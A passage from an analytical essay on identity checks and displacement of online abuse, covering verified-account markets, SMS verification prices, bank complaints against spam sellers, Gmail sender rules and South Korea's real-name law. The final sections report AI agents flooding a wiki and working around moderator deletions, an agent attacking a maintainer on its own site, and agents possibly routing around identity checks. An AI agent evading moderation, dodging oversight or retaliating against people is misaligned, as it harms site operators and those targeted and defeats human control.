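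The phone check made accounts more expensive. The slides for the talk *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* list prices of $85 to $500 per thousand verified Google accounts, compared with $8 per thousand unverified Yahoo accounts. But sellers found a way to avoid most of the cost of verification. They solved one CAPTCHA to get a free internet phone number, used it to claim five forwarding numbers from Google's own phone service, and verified five accounts with each, for a total of 25 accounts. Human solvers charged 70 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, so the phone numbers cost almost nothing.

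This method accounted for 60% to 80% of the verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January, and the market price fell by 30% to 40%. In January Google blocked the free numbers that sellers were getting this way and limited some other numbers to one account each. Prices recovered. When the researchers bought another batch of accounts in April, the phone company behind 80% of the earlier accounts had supplied the numbers for only 12% of the new ones. Sellers had found internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before.

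So Google's change pushed sellers to another method and raised the price of their accounts. The researchers didn't measure how much abuse the higher price prevented, but it should have stopped abuse that was barely profitable. Google also had to keep monitoring where the phone numbers came from, because the phone check alone no longer cost sellers much.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index, covering most of the world, of the price of a text-message verification code for a fake account. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

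An account in the earlier rate-limit example brought in $1.80 before moderators removed it. At that return, an account registered with an American phone number would be worth buying, but one registered with a Japanese number would not. But most platforms accept numbers from anywhere, so Japan's strict rules do little to protect a site that also takes British numbers.

Before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. WhatsApp and Telegram users can see the country code of the number, so anyone posing as a local voter needs a local number. Facebook readers don't see the number, so a Russian one works there. An identity rule in one country is therefore more effective when users can see which country an account comes from.

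Russia has since banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025, vendors had stopped selling verifications from Russian numbers, but vendors operating from Russia still sold verifications from other countries' numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. The UK has banned SIM farms, the banks of phone cards that receive verification codes. Police raids can also remove many cards at once. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025) reports that police seized more than 40,000 active SIM cards from a single network. Dividing the 49 million accounts by the cards seized gives about 1,200 accounts per card, although the network had probably used up many other cards before the raid.

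### The banks behind spam sales

Switching isn't always easy for abusers. The best evidence is that a seller who loses a bank can't replace it as easily as a spammer can replace a lost domain, which takes only minutes.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examines sellers of counterfeit medicines and software, who paid spammers a commission on each sale. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in spam. A seller that lost its bank could take weeks to find another. The old bank might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds.

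Brand owners began making test purchases to see which bank received the money, and then complained to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. The researchers followed 233 merchant accounts that went out of use and tried to buy from each seller again. Brand owners had complained about 48 of the accounts.

| What happened to the next purchase | No complaint | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
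| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Most of the sellers moved, and the overall failure rate hardly rose. But the two trades differed. For software, the failure rate rose from 18% to 38% after a complaint, while for medicines it fell slightly, to 13%. The numbers are small, with only 16 software accounts in the complaint group. But the researchers also found that software sellers had told their advertisers they were closing, and that one participant in a Russian-language forum had written that the sun was setting on the business.

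The researchers' explanation is that brand owners pursued every software seller and complained about each new account as it appeared. A bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble almost at once, so switching banks stopped being a realistic option for sellers. The campaign against medicine sellers was less thorough, and their trade was larger and more profitable.

Sellers responded in ways that anyone checking agents' operators should expect. Two software sellers stopped selling the complaining brand's products and kept their banks. Some pharmacies replaced branded pills with generic ones so that brand owners had less to complain about. Others asked customers for identity documents to try to screen out test purchases. After one seller began requiring photo ID from new customers, one of its advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy (2016) reported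 that payment processors working with such sellers were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

Requiring photo ID hurt sales even among people willing to buy pills from sellers they didn't know. Honest sites that require ID will probably lose some visitors too.

### Gmail and the sender's record

Gmail checks bulk senders when it receives their mail. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Authentication lets Gmail confirm that a message comes from the domain it names. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025 and now delays or rejects mail that doesn't comply.

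An earlier rule had already required some form of authentication. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the rule cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites a later Google figure of 265 billion fewer in 2024. Both figures count unauthenticated mail rather than spam, so they leave out a spammer who buys a domain, authenticates it properly and keeps sending.

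Authentication is still useful because it lets Gmail count unwanted mail against the domain that sent it. Without it, spammers can send mail in a bank's name, and blocking that name would hurt the bank. The check doesn't need to reveal who owns the domain. A new domain has no good record to lose, but it also doesn't get the benefits of having one.

Gmail's requirement is also harder to escape by moving. Spammers have to get through Gmail to reach its users, whichever registrar or host they use. If they target people with other email providers instead, they lose the Gmail audience. CNNIC's requirement was easier to escape because people could open a .ru site just as easily as a .cn one.

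### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them, which usually meant collecting national registration numbers. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld.

The country's Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It saw no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. It also gave weight to the harm to anonymous speech and the risk of leaks. The court was deciding whether the rule was lawful and didn't calculate a displacement ratio. But the case shows that honest users move too, which a count of abusive posts would miss. If a site lost a tenth of its spam and a tenth of its honest posts, spam would make up the same share of its posts as before.

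### What changes when agents do the moving

Agents reduce the labor cost of switching but not the fees. Suppose an operator has to move 200 sites to new domains. At ten minutes a site and $15 an hour, a person's time would cost $500, while an agent might cost $20.

| Price of a domain | Total with human labour | Total with an agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $700 | $220 | 69% |
| $10 | $2,500 | $2,020 | 19% |

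Agents weaken a rule most where fees were already low. They can't shorten a waiting period or recover money that a bank is withholding.

Whether an agent can move to another venue depends on what it is publishing. The operator of the kettle site can choose among more than a thousand domain endings and many hosts, but Wikipedia has no close substitute. After editors blocked TomWikiAssist, it could still publish any number of articles on its own blog, but probably for far fewer readers. The ratio might be 1 when measured by articles, but it would be much lower when measured by people misled.

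Displacement can also make abuse worse. A maintainer closed MJ Rathbun's proposal with one click, but the project couldn't remove the attack that followed on the agent's own site. A ratio that counted the rejected proposal and the blog post as one incident each would give them equal weight.

Some kinds of abuse survive a move to another registrar or host more easily than others. A planted claim can mislead an AI assistant from any page the assistant retrieves, and an attack on a named person can do harm from any public address. A site that depends on advertising, however, needs visitors and someone to pay it. If the largest search engines and advertising companies required sites to have an accountable operator, changing registrar and host would not avoid the check. The operator might rent space on a site that had already passed, or buy visitors elsewhere, but either would reduce the profit.

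Identity checks are still weakest against borrowed identities. A phone code costs ten cents, only twice as much as a page on the kettle site. A bank account or national login costs far more to borrow, and the person lending it takes a risk. But stronger checks also keep out more honest people and put more of their data in one place, as happened in South Korea.

On this evidence, if one country's registrars required agents' operators to identify themselves, most of the abuse would probably move abroad, as it did with .cn. The same requirement would do more good if the companies that control access to readers or money imposed it.

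### Agents that misbehave without their operator's intent

The displacement argument applies only if someone wants the abuse to continue. OpenAI didn't want its test agents to fill DSEwiki with posts, so it had no reason to borrow an identity or look for a more permissive wiki. The main benefit of identifying an operator like that is that other people can contact it, which the DSEwiki moderator had no way to do.

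Identification could also give careless operators a reason to supervise their agents, if the law made them liable for the damage. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 10% chance of causing $10,000 of damage, and supervision costing $300 would prevent it. If victims can trace the operator only one time in twenty, the operator expects to pay $50 in damages and has no financial reason to supervise. If victims can always trace the operator, the expected payment rises to $1,000, and supervision is cheaper. This wouldn't work on an operator who had no money to lose or had registered under a borrowed name.

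An agent may look for a way around an identity requirement even if its operator wouldn't. OpenAI's agents had already worked around the moderator's deletions. An agent that needs somewhere to leave notes might respond to an identity check by trying other sites until it finds one without a check, which would often be a small wiki with few moderators.

The agent therefore shouldn't decide whether to identify itself. If the operator's network signed every outgoing request, the signature would lead back to the same company even if the agent changed its username on each edit. DSEwiki would have needed only a way to read the signature, not a rule of its own.
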